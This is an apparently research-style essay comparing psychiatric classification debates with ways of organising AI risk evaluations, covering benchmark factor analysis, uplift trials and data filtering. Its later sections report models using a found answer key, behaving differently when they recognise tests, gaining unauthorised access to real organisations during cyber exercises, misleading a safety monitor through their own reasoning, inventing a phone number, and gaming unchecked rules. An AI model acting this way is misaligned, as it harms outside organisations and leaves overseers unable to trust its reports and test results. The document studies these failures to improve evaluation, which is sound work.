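Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, thought Robins and Guze's method assumed what it was supposed to prove. Robins and Guze treated a disorder running in families as strong evidence that it was a distinct illness, but traits that vary by degree, such as blood pressure, run in families too. Under Kendell and Jablensky's stricter test, a diagnosis defined by symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity", where few people fall, separates it from health and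 from neighbouring disorders. A diagnosis defined by something more basic, such as the extra chromosome in Down syndrome, is valid if that feature clearly distinguishes it from similar conditions.

Most psychiatric diagnoses had not passed this test, but Kendell and Jablensky still considered many invaluable because they help clinicians predict how a patient will fare. By their definitions, a diagnosis is either valid or not, while its usefulness varies by degree and depends on who is using it. For example, the concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a scientist studying the genetics of psychosis.

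By analogy, a capability threshold would mark a natural boundary only if few models scored near it. Anthropic has said its thresholds do not fall into natural levels, and Mythos 5.1 scored just above the notable mark on one test. Such a threshold is a practical choice, but it can still be useful.

### Whales and sharks

HiTOP's dimensions don't need a zone of rarity, but Haeffel, Jeronimus and colleagues (2022) object in *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations* that HiTOP is like a classification of animals by overall resemblance. Whales and sharks both live in the sea, swim with fins and eat fish, so a researcher who analysed such features would group them together. Biologists give more weight to features inherited from a common ancestor. Symptoms can mislead in the same way. Influenza and Lyme disease both cause fatigue, headache and body aches, while two people with lupus may have completely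 different symptoms.

Haeffel and colleagues also doubt that genetics can confirm HiTOP's structure. Researchers have found that dog ownership and scores on a scale made from randomly chosen personality questions are both heritable. If nearly every measurable difference between people is partly heritable, a dimension's heritability is little evidence that the dimension is real.

HiTOP's developers replied in *Answering Questions About the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (2022) that many of these concerns were unwarranted. They describe the system as deliberately free of theory about causes and designed so that new data can prove it wrong. They also cite evidence that its dimensions relate to facts outside the symptom reports. According to *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology*, HiTOP's dimensions are better than traditional diagnoses at predicting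 impairment, suicidality and whether people seek treatment.

A longer list of features that included lungs, warm blood and milk would probably place whales with other mammals, so the whale example is a weaker objection than it sounds. But Haeffel and colleagues are right that the result depends on which features someone chose to record. The same problem could arise in AI evaluation. Models might do well on a biology test by recalling published papers and on a chemistry test by eliminating implausible answers, and the scores could correlate even though the models reached them in different ways.

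Psychiatrists can't easily settle such disputes with evidence, because the rival schemes have different standards of evidence. *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* (Zautra, 2024) compares the DSM, HiTOP and RDoC with network models, which treat a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another.

| Scheme | What its supporters think a disorder is | What they mainly count as validity |
|---|---|---|
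| DSM | A distinct syndrome | Predicting the course of the illness and the response to treatment |
| HiTOP | A position on underlying dimensions | Accounting for which symptoms occur together |
| Network models | Symptoms that cause one another | Surviving tests of a theory about those causes |
| RDoC | A disturbance in systems of brain and behaviour | Links to biology |

Each scheme can therefore pass its own test but fail the other schemes' tests. Insel, the NIMH director who turned away from the DSM, said it had "0% validity" because its categories lacked known biological causes. Zautra also found that experts make important decisions in all four schemes. In HiTOP, for example, experts separated bodily complaints from the internalizing spectrum by judgment rather than by factor analysis.

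Zautra suggests usefulness, especially the ability to predict outcomes, as a provisional common standard. AI evaluators can apply the same standard to both risk categories and extracted dimensions, each of which should help predict something that wasn't used to construct it.

### Is the general factor just model size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns examined whether factor analysis of AI test scores finds abilities or only model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

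An ordinary factor analysis with five factors produced one that dominated the rest. It accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained, and size predicted about 47% of the variation in models' positions on it. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences each capability and the capabilities influence the test scores:

capability = w × log(size) + the part that size doesn't explain

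He also adjusted the test scores for guessing and for the S-shaped way they rise with ability. The dominant factor disappeared, leaving three substantial ones with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns's results support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. When he made the S-shaped adjustment but left size out of the model, he got nearly the same three shares (41%, 37% and 14%). So the adjustment, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also still predicts between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors.

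The evidence on fit is mixed as well. The model that included size did better on two indices that penalise complicated models, but slightly worse on measures of how closely each model reproduced the data. For example, it scored 0.978 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.984 for the model without size.

Kearns also tested prediction by setting aside one group of questions at a time, estimating the models' capabilities from the other 18 groups, and using the weakest 80% of results on the group set aside to predict the strongest 20%. This kind of prediction is close to what a regulator needs, because the models that matter most are usually stronger than those already tested.

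| Method | Average squared error on the strongest results |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One group, which tests reasoning about sequences of events, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two methods' averages. Both methods, however, predicted much better than size alone, so the scores contain information about capability that size does not.

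Larger models may score higher because they are more capable, in which case a factor that tracks size still measures capability. But the factor can't show whether models have one ability or several that grow together. Among children aged 6 to 16, vocabulary and long-jump distance both rise with age. If each correlated with age at 0.9 and they had no other link, they would correlate with each other at 0.81. A factor analyst could easily mistake them for one ability, but among ten-year-olds the correlation would almost disappear.

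### A test of economic benchmarks

Developers seldom publish the size of recent models, but release date can serve as the equivalent of age. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used release date to test whether one expert category, "economic" benchmarks, measures something that general tests don't. These benchmarks are supposed to represent paid professional work, and companies and regulators increasingly look at them.

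The data came from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026. After excluding models and benchmarks with too few results, Zhu had 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model run at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed the predictions and their pass marks before the analysis, which makes it harder to choose a favourable standard afterwards.

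| Prediction | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the shared variance | 74.5%: passed |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%: passed |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks the factor's share | A drop of at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points: narrowly failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor, with all four loading at least 0.40 on it | No separate factor: failed |
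| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | A reliable gain overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | Passed with linear methods |

A model's release date therefore predicted half of the variation in the main factor. The factor is still meaningful, because newer models are better at many tasks. But a leaderboard that compares models from different years partly ranks them by age. A buyer choosing between models released in the same month needs to know about the differences that release date doesn't explain.

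The near miss on the third prediction is not very informative because the margin of error ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu used only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points and the prediction passed easily.

Zhu had chosen parallel analysis in advance to decide how many factors to keep, and it supported only one, even after Zhu removed the effect of date. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.50 or more on the same one. But that factor correlated with another at 0.67, and no rule supported keeping three. Zhu treats the result as a hypothesis for a later study.

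Zhu hid each of four economic benchmarks in turn and estimated its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (uncertainty interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions improved reliably for three of the four benchmarks, but not for the one testing agents that deal with customers.

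The gain came from linear methods, which add up weighted factor scores. Decision-tree methods, which group models by a series of cut-offs, did better with the single average than with the factor scores. But they predicted the economic scores less accurately overall, which is some reason to trust the linear result more. However, Zhu had not chosen the method in advance, so this success is weaker evidence than the fixed pass marks suggest.

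The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. The tests therefore seem to measure useful differences that a single average misses, but those differences aren't specific to economic work. Each prediction for an economic benchmark could also draw on the other three, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a stronger test.

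### How several factors can predict better when only one passes

Analysts who count factors and analysts who predict scores look for effects of different sizes. In Zhu's data, the second factor explained 0.91 times as much variance as a single test contributes. It failed parallel analysis because random data of the same size could produce a value as high as 1.57.

An invented example shows how much such a rule can miss. Suppose every pair of 12 tests correlates at 0.72, except for two biology tests that correlate at 0.86. Their higher correlation creates a second factor, but it explains only about 0.4 times as much variance as a single test has, so the rule would drop it. Yet predicting one biology test from the average of the other 11 tests gives an average squared error of 0.28. Giving the other biology test its proper weight reduces that error by more than a fifth, to 0.22.

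Neither analyst has made a mistake, because the two biology tests share something, but not enough to stand out among 12 tests. Zhu recommends that developers of a new benchmark report both kinds of result and say which one supports their claim. For dangerous capabilities, prediction seems more important, because a skill shared by only two tests could be the one whose absence stops most attackers.

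### Factors describe groups of models

Even a factor that passes both tests depends on which models the analyst included and how many times each one counted. Using one configuration per model raised the main factor's share in Zhu's data from 74.5% to 90.2%, even though the set of models stayed the same. Similarly, in psychiatry, Haeffel and colleagues cite research in which one of HiTOP's most basic divisions, between internalizing and externalizing problems, did not hold up when the researchers considered other ages and diagnoses.

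A factor also summarises differences between models, so it need not correspond to a mechanism inside any one of them. Across a group of typists, speed and accuracy go together because skilled typists are better at both, but a typist who tries to go faster will probably make more mistakes. Haeffel and colleagues quote another example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who noted that every animal with a heart also has a kidney, even though they are different organs.

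If biology and coding scores rise together across a hundred models, evaluators can make a reasonable guess at the biology score of a new model from the same population based on its coding score. The correlation doesn't show how extra training on code would change one model's biology score. A developer could find that out by testing the model before and after the training.

### Do the categories pass the same tests?

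Evaluators should examine risk categories in the same way as data-driven dimensions. One standard test is whether measures of the same thing agree with each other more than with measures of other things. An evaluator could test biology and cyber skills with both short questions and long tasks. If the categories correspond to distinct abilities, scores on the short biology questions should correlate more with scores on the long biology task than with scores on the short cyber questions. If the format matters more, scores on the two sets of short questions should correlate most.

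The available evidence gives little support to expert categories. Zhu's economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with each other, and the studies by Desai and Ren described earlier suggested similar overlap between categories. But all three used general benchmarks or short questions, so they don't show whether a long laboratory-planning task belongs with other biology tests or with other long tasks.

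Defenders of categories can reply that they group tests by the harm the tests are relevant to, and never claimed that each heading measures one ability. A single biological weapons attack, for example, may require unrelated skills. The DSM similarly defines PTSD partly by a cause, exposure to a traumatic event, and Haeffel and colleagues argue that this allows the diagnosis to cover people with very different symptoms.

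This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a category because its tests don't correlate, but it doesn't justify averaging such different tests into one biology score. Defenders of a category that groups tests by the harm they are relevant to still need to show that the results predict how much a model helps people cause that harm.

### Uplift as an outside check

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure this help. They define uplift as a ratio:

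U = people's performance with AI / people's performance without it

One recommended study design compares three groups: people with ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the model, and the model alone. The model-only group shows whether the people using the model contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

Because such trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Evaluators could then estimate a new model's uplift with a weighted sum of its scores:

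U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + …

Each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from earlier trials. An analyst could use the same approach to compare the two ways of organising evaluations. They would predict uplift once from category averages and once from factor scores, then check which predictions are more accurate for models left out of the fitting.

That comparison would need many trials, because testing one model on people gives only one value of U for a given task. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised them for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. In Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1, the automated test results for novel weapons looked more worrying than the experts' ratings, which is a reason not to rely on benchmark scores in the meantime. But the experts did not measure uplift, so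 this is only indirect evidence that the scores overstated the danger.

A fairly small trial can detect a large effect, but detecting a moderate one takes many more people. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without AI. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 30 people in each group has a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, which is a fivefold uplift. The same trial would detect a rise to 20% only about one time in five, and detecting that rise reliably would take about 330 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect, but a developer who adopted that figure could easily miss a doubling.

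The ratio also doesn't show how many successes AI adds. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second adds ten times as many successes. If only people with AI succeed, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. But the group without AI could also have failed by chance. If novices have a 5% success rate without AI, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 will succeed.

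For ethical reasons, researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that a substitute task predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation. A task that only just met this standard would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers would still have to infer from those similar tasks to a real attack.

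### Harms too rare to check against

Evaluators of catastrophic risks can't check their predictions as a psychiatrist can eventually check a prognosis, by following the patient. Suppose 20 models each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of no catastrophe that year is 82%. If the risk were 0.1% per model, it would be 98%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore provide little evidence about which risk is correct, even though one is ten times the other.

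Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If a model tests as dangerous and its developer restricts it, the absence of a catastrophe could mean that the test was wrong or that the restrictions worked. Lesser harms, such as ordinary cyberattacks, are common enough to study, but a score that predicts data theft may not predict an attack that disables a power grid.

Loss of control is even harder to check, because it may involve no attacker whose performance researchers could measure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of its authors independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. None of the studies did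 well on the last criterion.

Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for most of the properties "weakly plausible". They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They argue that responsible researchers may never get strong evidence for the most dangerous properties. A realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet and resist shutdown would require letting it try.

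Evaluators can't confirm that a measure would predict a catastrophe, whether it is based on risk categories or dimensions. They can still rule out some poor measures, such as a score that fails to predict performance on harmless versions of the same work.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this is not always true. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and suspected that the questions came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

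Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of model internals, which found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real conversations. These signs don't establish that recognition changed the model's behaviour, but experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, provide better evidence of such an effect. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased.

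Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model deceives people in 5% of tests and a regulator allows up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, so the model exceeds the limit even though its test result was within it.

Averaging more results doesn't reveal whether a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Over an equal mix of the two settings, a model that always misbehaves in ordinary use and never in tests would have the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both. Sorting the scores by hazard or by correlation doesn't reveal the difference either, since both schemes start from the same scores. If some models recognise tests more often than others and behave better when they do, scores on the most recognisable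 safety tests would correlate across models. Factor analysis could then produce a dimension that reflects test recognition, which an analyst might mislabel "alignment".

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test by its own skill has the capability, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, because the model may have held back. High scores also need checking. In the BrowseComp case, Opus 4.6 got answers from the answer key instead of doing the research that the test was meant to measure.

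Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend giving a model the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and limiting any safety claim to what the comparison supports. This should be practical for coding, where an evaluator can present a benchmark problem as a routine request. It is much harder for specially designed red-team scenarios, which have no ordinary version for comparison.

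## Which dangers does each scheme miss?

Even if every model performed at its full ability on every test, evaluators could still miss a danger because a broad score hid it or nobody had written a test for it.

### What a general factor leaves out

Suppose a general factor explains 75% of the variance in scores on a test of hazardous biology, roughly the share implied by Ren and colleagues' correlations between general capability and hazardous knowledge. Scores among models with the same general ability would still have half the standard deviation of scores overall, since the unexplained share of the variance is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5.

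A model of average general ability therefore scores one standard deviation above the mean if its remainder is two standard deviations above average. If remainders are normally distributed, about 2.3% of models with average general ability score at least that high. Some of the remainder is random error, which repeated testing would average out. If error made up a fifth of the remainder's variance, averaging it out would lower the share to about 1.3%.

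These shares are small, but an attacker can choose among models. With 40 unrelated models of average ability, there is a 60% chance that at least one scores a full standard deviation above the mean.

The remainder matters even more if a regulator closely tests only the models with the highest general ability. If it tests the top 2.3%, then under the same assumptions it would miss nearly half of the models in the top 2.3% on the biology test. Testing the top 16% instead would reduce the share it misses to about 3%.

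The specific part of a score may also matter more for harm than the general part. In the earlier example of a four-step attack, only help with the hard step made much difference to a novice's chances. Many models can explain basic laboratory work or draft a plan. If the hard step depends on rare knowledge, the most dangerous model is the one that has that knowledge, even if other models are better at most other tasks.

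### Models trained to break the pattern

The calculation assumes that the remainders follow a normal distribution, but developers can change them on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list based on biothreat-related papers, which removed about 8% of the main training data.

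The filter lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, about chance, on a hazardous-biology test that didn't show the model the answer options together. The average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. An evaluator who knew only the general averages would have predicted almost the same biology score for the models with and without the filter.

On a multiple-choice version, accuracy fell only from 43.0% to 35.4%, still well above chance. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference. The questions came from WMDP, the benchmark used for Ren's correlations. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's original biology section. They had removed the questions that were easiest to guess, but some shortcuts may have remained. If generally capable models are also better at finding shortcuts, Ren's correlations overstate how closely hazardous knowledge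 follows general ability.

Other researchers have separated general and specific abilities in similar ways. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual words and parts of words from training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect at Anthropic, where filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance performance.

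A developer may be able to switch a specific ability on and off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small modules to a network and train each one on a single subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Without its virology module, the model performs much like one that never saw the virology data, while its core abilities stay close to normal. A developer could give one user the version with virology and another the version without it, and the two versions would have nearly the same general score. The performance gap on the removed subject widened with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

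However, filtering a model's training data does not guarantee a low score. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Yet gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of that model, was the only one clearly ahead of human experts on the virology test in Meta's report. Filtered models can also use information they are given. O'Brien's filtered models did well on 1,000 hazardous-biology questions when they could read a relevant abstract, so evaluators need to test a model with the tools it will have in use.

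Specialised biological models pose a more basic problem for a general factor. ESM-2, a family of models trained only on protein sequences, can't be tested on mathematics or reading, so it has no score on a factor extracted from such tests. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of it with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared each model's predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements.

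Without filtering, the rank correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest. With filtering, it was only 0.071 higher, or 36% of the unfiltered gain (uncertainty interval 13% to 60%). For non-viral proteins, the gain with filtering was 99% of the gain without it.

Maiwald and colleagues also produced the reverse pattern, in which a specific ability rises while broader ability falls slightly. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 in computing time for the largest model. In the 650-million-parameter model, this training made predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse.

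Category averages can also hide differences within a category. Filtering lowered the largest model's correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 tests on viral proteins. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, where the correlation fell by 0.342, while two other families hardly changed. The average therefore understates the filter's effect on retroviruses and overstates its effect on the other two families.

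### Incidents during cybersecurity tests

Evaluators who work from a list of categories may examine each listed danger closely but never look for others. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

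All four happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. One model recognised that its target was real but continued, assuming it was part of the exercise. Another repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they weren't.

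The configuration error can't fully explain this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

A category for cyber misuse would have covered only part of this. Its tests measure whether a model can break into systems, and these models could. But a misuse threat model assumes a person who wants to cause harm, and the only people involved here were evaluators running an exercise. The category's thresholds also concern advanced skill, whereas the July report describes basic techniques, so a model well below the threshold for serious cyberattack might have done the same.

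Misalignment fits the events better, though in July Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, so tests for scheming or power-seeking could easily have missed the problem.

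Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, and it does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. Its existing categories therefore covered them, but before the incidents it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

A statistical dimension would have had the same gap, because factor analysis can't use results from a test that nobody has run.

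It is also unclear whether a "recklessness" dimension extracted from existing tests would have predicted the behaviour. After the incidents, Anthropic simulated similar situations. One simulation was a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution, and another gave models ordinary technical tasks that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in other technical tasks |
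|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Across the eight models, the two rates correlate at only about 0.22. With so few models, the true correlation could be from about −0.57 to 0.80, so the results don't rule out a shared dimension. But using one test to predict the other is risky. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the ordinary technical tasks, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cybersecurity runs.

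### Looking for behaviour without a list

Some methods let evaluators find behaviour they didn't specify in advance. One is to give an AI agent a long real-world task and read the record of what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

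The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process. A benchmark that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this and counted the run as a success. The agent had also changed its method, without being asked, to reduce its own running costs.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is hard to repeat and can't rank models reliably, because each task runs only a few times. Records can also be hundreds of millions of tokens long, so even an automated search may miss something important. An expert still has to judge what the search finds, such as whether an invented phone number is a trivial workaround or a sign of a wider willingness to deceive.

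Automated auditing covers more situations. In Anthropic's version, one AI model constructs scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour in another. Anthropic uses the tool before every release and has published a version called Petri. The tool still gave Anthropic no warning of misalignment as severe as in the incidents. It reproduced similar behaviour only after researchers had described the kind of scenario to build.

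Those results are also hard to interpret because, in every simulated cybersecurity run with severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. An AI auditor can vary a scenario many times, but it may struggle to make one that a model would take for real.

Anthropic also ran a much larger search of existing records. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is useful evidence about that danger, but people had chosen the sign the search looked for. An earlier search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while preparing material for an outside investigation by METR.

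An automated reader can also accept a model's own account of events. One of Anthropic's monitors, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident record. The model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Clustering can sort behaviour that nobody has categorised yet. Anthropic used AI classifiers to find biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training records and group it by form. In the largest group, 42.1% of flagged episodes, the model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. Other common forms included inventing an excuse to give up and guessing what the answer key contained.

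The form closest to the most serious incident, in which the model dismissed a situation as unreal, made up only 0.5% of the flagged episodes. Since the classifiers flagged roughly 2% of all episodes, it appeared in about one in 10,000 training episodes. An analyst who reviewed the largest clusters first would probably have reached it late, even though a cluster's size does not indicate how harmful its contents are.

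The search for biased reasoning also began with a human label. Anthropic had not tracked the behaviour closely until it investigated the incidents. Clustering then revealed forms of the behaviour that the label did not specify, but people had to recognise the general problem first.

### Which failure is more likely

Broad dimensions make evaluators more likely to overlook a danger that an existing test could detect, while risk categories make them more likely to leave a danger untested, either because it fits none of the listed categories or because no test in the right category covers the situation where it arises.

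Supporters of dimensions can reply that evaluators can keep the individual scores. An evaluator can use a model's general ability to predict its biology score, then investigate any large gap between the predicted and actual scores. A score far above the prediction could mean that the model had special training in biology. A score far below it could mean that the developer filtered the training data or that the model is deliberately underperforming. This comparison is more informative than the biology score alone, but the evaluator still has to run the biology test, and experts had to decide that such a test was worth writing.

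Defenders of categories can again argue that categories can be revised, since Anthropic has added the new scenarios to its standard pre-release testing. But someone has to notice a problem before anyone can revise the categories, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the activity. Anthropic found it because another company's disclosure prompted it to search its own records.

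Missing a known hazard is easier to prevent than missing one that nobody has listed. Developers can run specific tests for known hazards on every model, whatever its general score. To find unlisted dangers, they can read records, run automated audits and cluster behaviour, but none of these methods measures how much they have missed.

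## Which scheme can decision makers use?

A company has to decide whether to release a model even though its tests may have missed a danger. The people deciding need results they can understand and act on. Psychiatrists face a similar problem, and researchers have asked them which classifications help.

### What makes a diagnosis useful

Kendell and Jablensky judged a diagnosis by what it reveals about a patient's prognosis, likely response to treatment, and biological or social background. A year later, *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* called that standard too narrow because clinicians also use the DSM to communicate. A doctor who writes "panic disorder" in a referral letter tells the next doctor a lot in two words, whether or not the disorder has natural boundaries.

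Researchers usually measure clinical utility by asking clinicians to use a classification to describe a patient and then rate the classification. They rate how easy it was to use, how well it would help them communicate with colleagues and the patient, how fully it describes the patient's problems, and how much it would help them choose a treatment. These ratings are opinions, so a clinician may rate a system highly even if it leads to worse treatment. Few studies have checked whether this happens.

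The World Health Organization (WHO) took such opinions seriously when it prepared ICD-11, the latest edition of its classification. According to the Society of Clinical Psychology, its developers believed that frontline staff would miss chances to treat people if they could not easily understand and apply the system. The WHO's research included the two largest international surveys of mental health professionals to that point.

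### Clinicians compare the systems

Much of the direct comparison concerns personality disorders. In a 2014 study by Leslie Morey, Andrew Skodol and John Oldham, 337 American clinicians each described one of their own patients twice, once with the DSM's existing categories and once with a new model that combined categories with trait scores. The clinicians found the old categories easy to use and good for communicating with other professionals. In every other respect, including treatment planning, they rated the new model at least as useful.

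Benjamin Rottman and colleagues got a less favourable result for traits in 2009. They gave clinicians a patient's scores on the 30 traits of a standard personality model and asked which DSM disorder the patient had. The clinicians had trouble recognising the disorders and considered the trait profiles less useful than the DSM's criteria. The test favoured the DSM because the correct answer was always a DSM diagnosis, but it shows that experts may not recognise a pattern they already know by name when it is presented as a list of scores.

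In 2008 Robert Spitzer and colleagues asked a random national sample of psychiatrists and psychologists to apply five systems to a patient. The clinicians preferred prototype matching, in which they read a short description of a typical case and rate how closely the patient resembles it. They rated it above two systems that used only trait scores. Prototype matching keeps the familiar categories but lets clinicians rate how well a patient fits them. Anthropic's red-teamers did something similar when they compared a model's help with a specialist's.

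Some of these researchers had a stake in the outcome. Morey, Skodol and Oldham belonged to the group that had proposed the new model, and two of Spitzer's co-authors had developed one of the prototype systems.

More recent studies of HiTOP have also had mixed results. Balling and colleagues (2022) reported that clinicians who applied both HiTOP and the DSM to a written case rated HiTOP as more useful. Raskin and colleagues (2022) found that psychologists supported alternatives to the DSM in principle but were unfamiliar with HiTOP.

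Categories seem to work best for communication between colleagues, and dimensions for describing an individual. By analogy, a regulator who wants to alert a biosecurity agency may prefer a category, while an engineer who has to fix a model may prefer a dimensional profile.

### Two decisions about personality disorders

For DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association had to choose between the old categories and the new model. Under the new model, a clinician would rate how badly a patient's sense of self and relationships were impaired, then score five broad traits made up of 25 narrower ones. The model would keep six of the ten old disorders and redefine them using these ratings.

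In December 2012 the association's trustees kept all ten disorders, with their old criteria, in the main part of the manual and moved the new model to a later section for proposals that need further study. According to the manual, they wanted to preserve continuity with clinical practice while introducing the new approach. Reviewers had also questioned whether the evidence was strong enough and whether busy clinicians could use such a complicated system.

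The WHO made a bolder change in ICD-11, which its member states approved in 2019. A clinician decides whether a patient has a personality disorder, rates it as mild, moderate or severe, and can then add any of five trait descriptions, such as detachment or disinhibition. The developers had evidence that personality problems vary by degree, and that severity helps predict future impairment and how much care a patient needs. They also wanted a system that health workers around the world could use, and one severity rating is easier to learn than ten sets of criteria. They kept an optional "borderline pattern" label as a concession to people who valued the old diagnosis.

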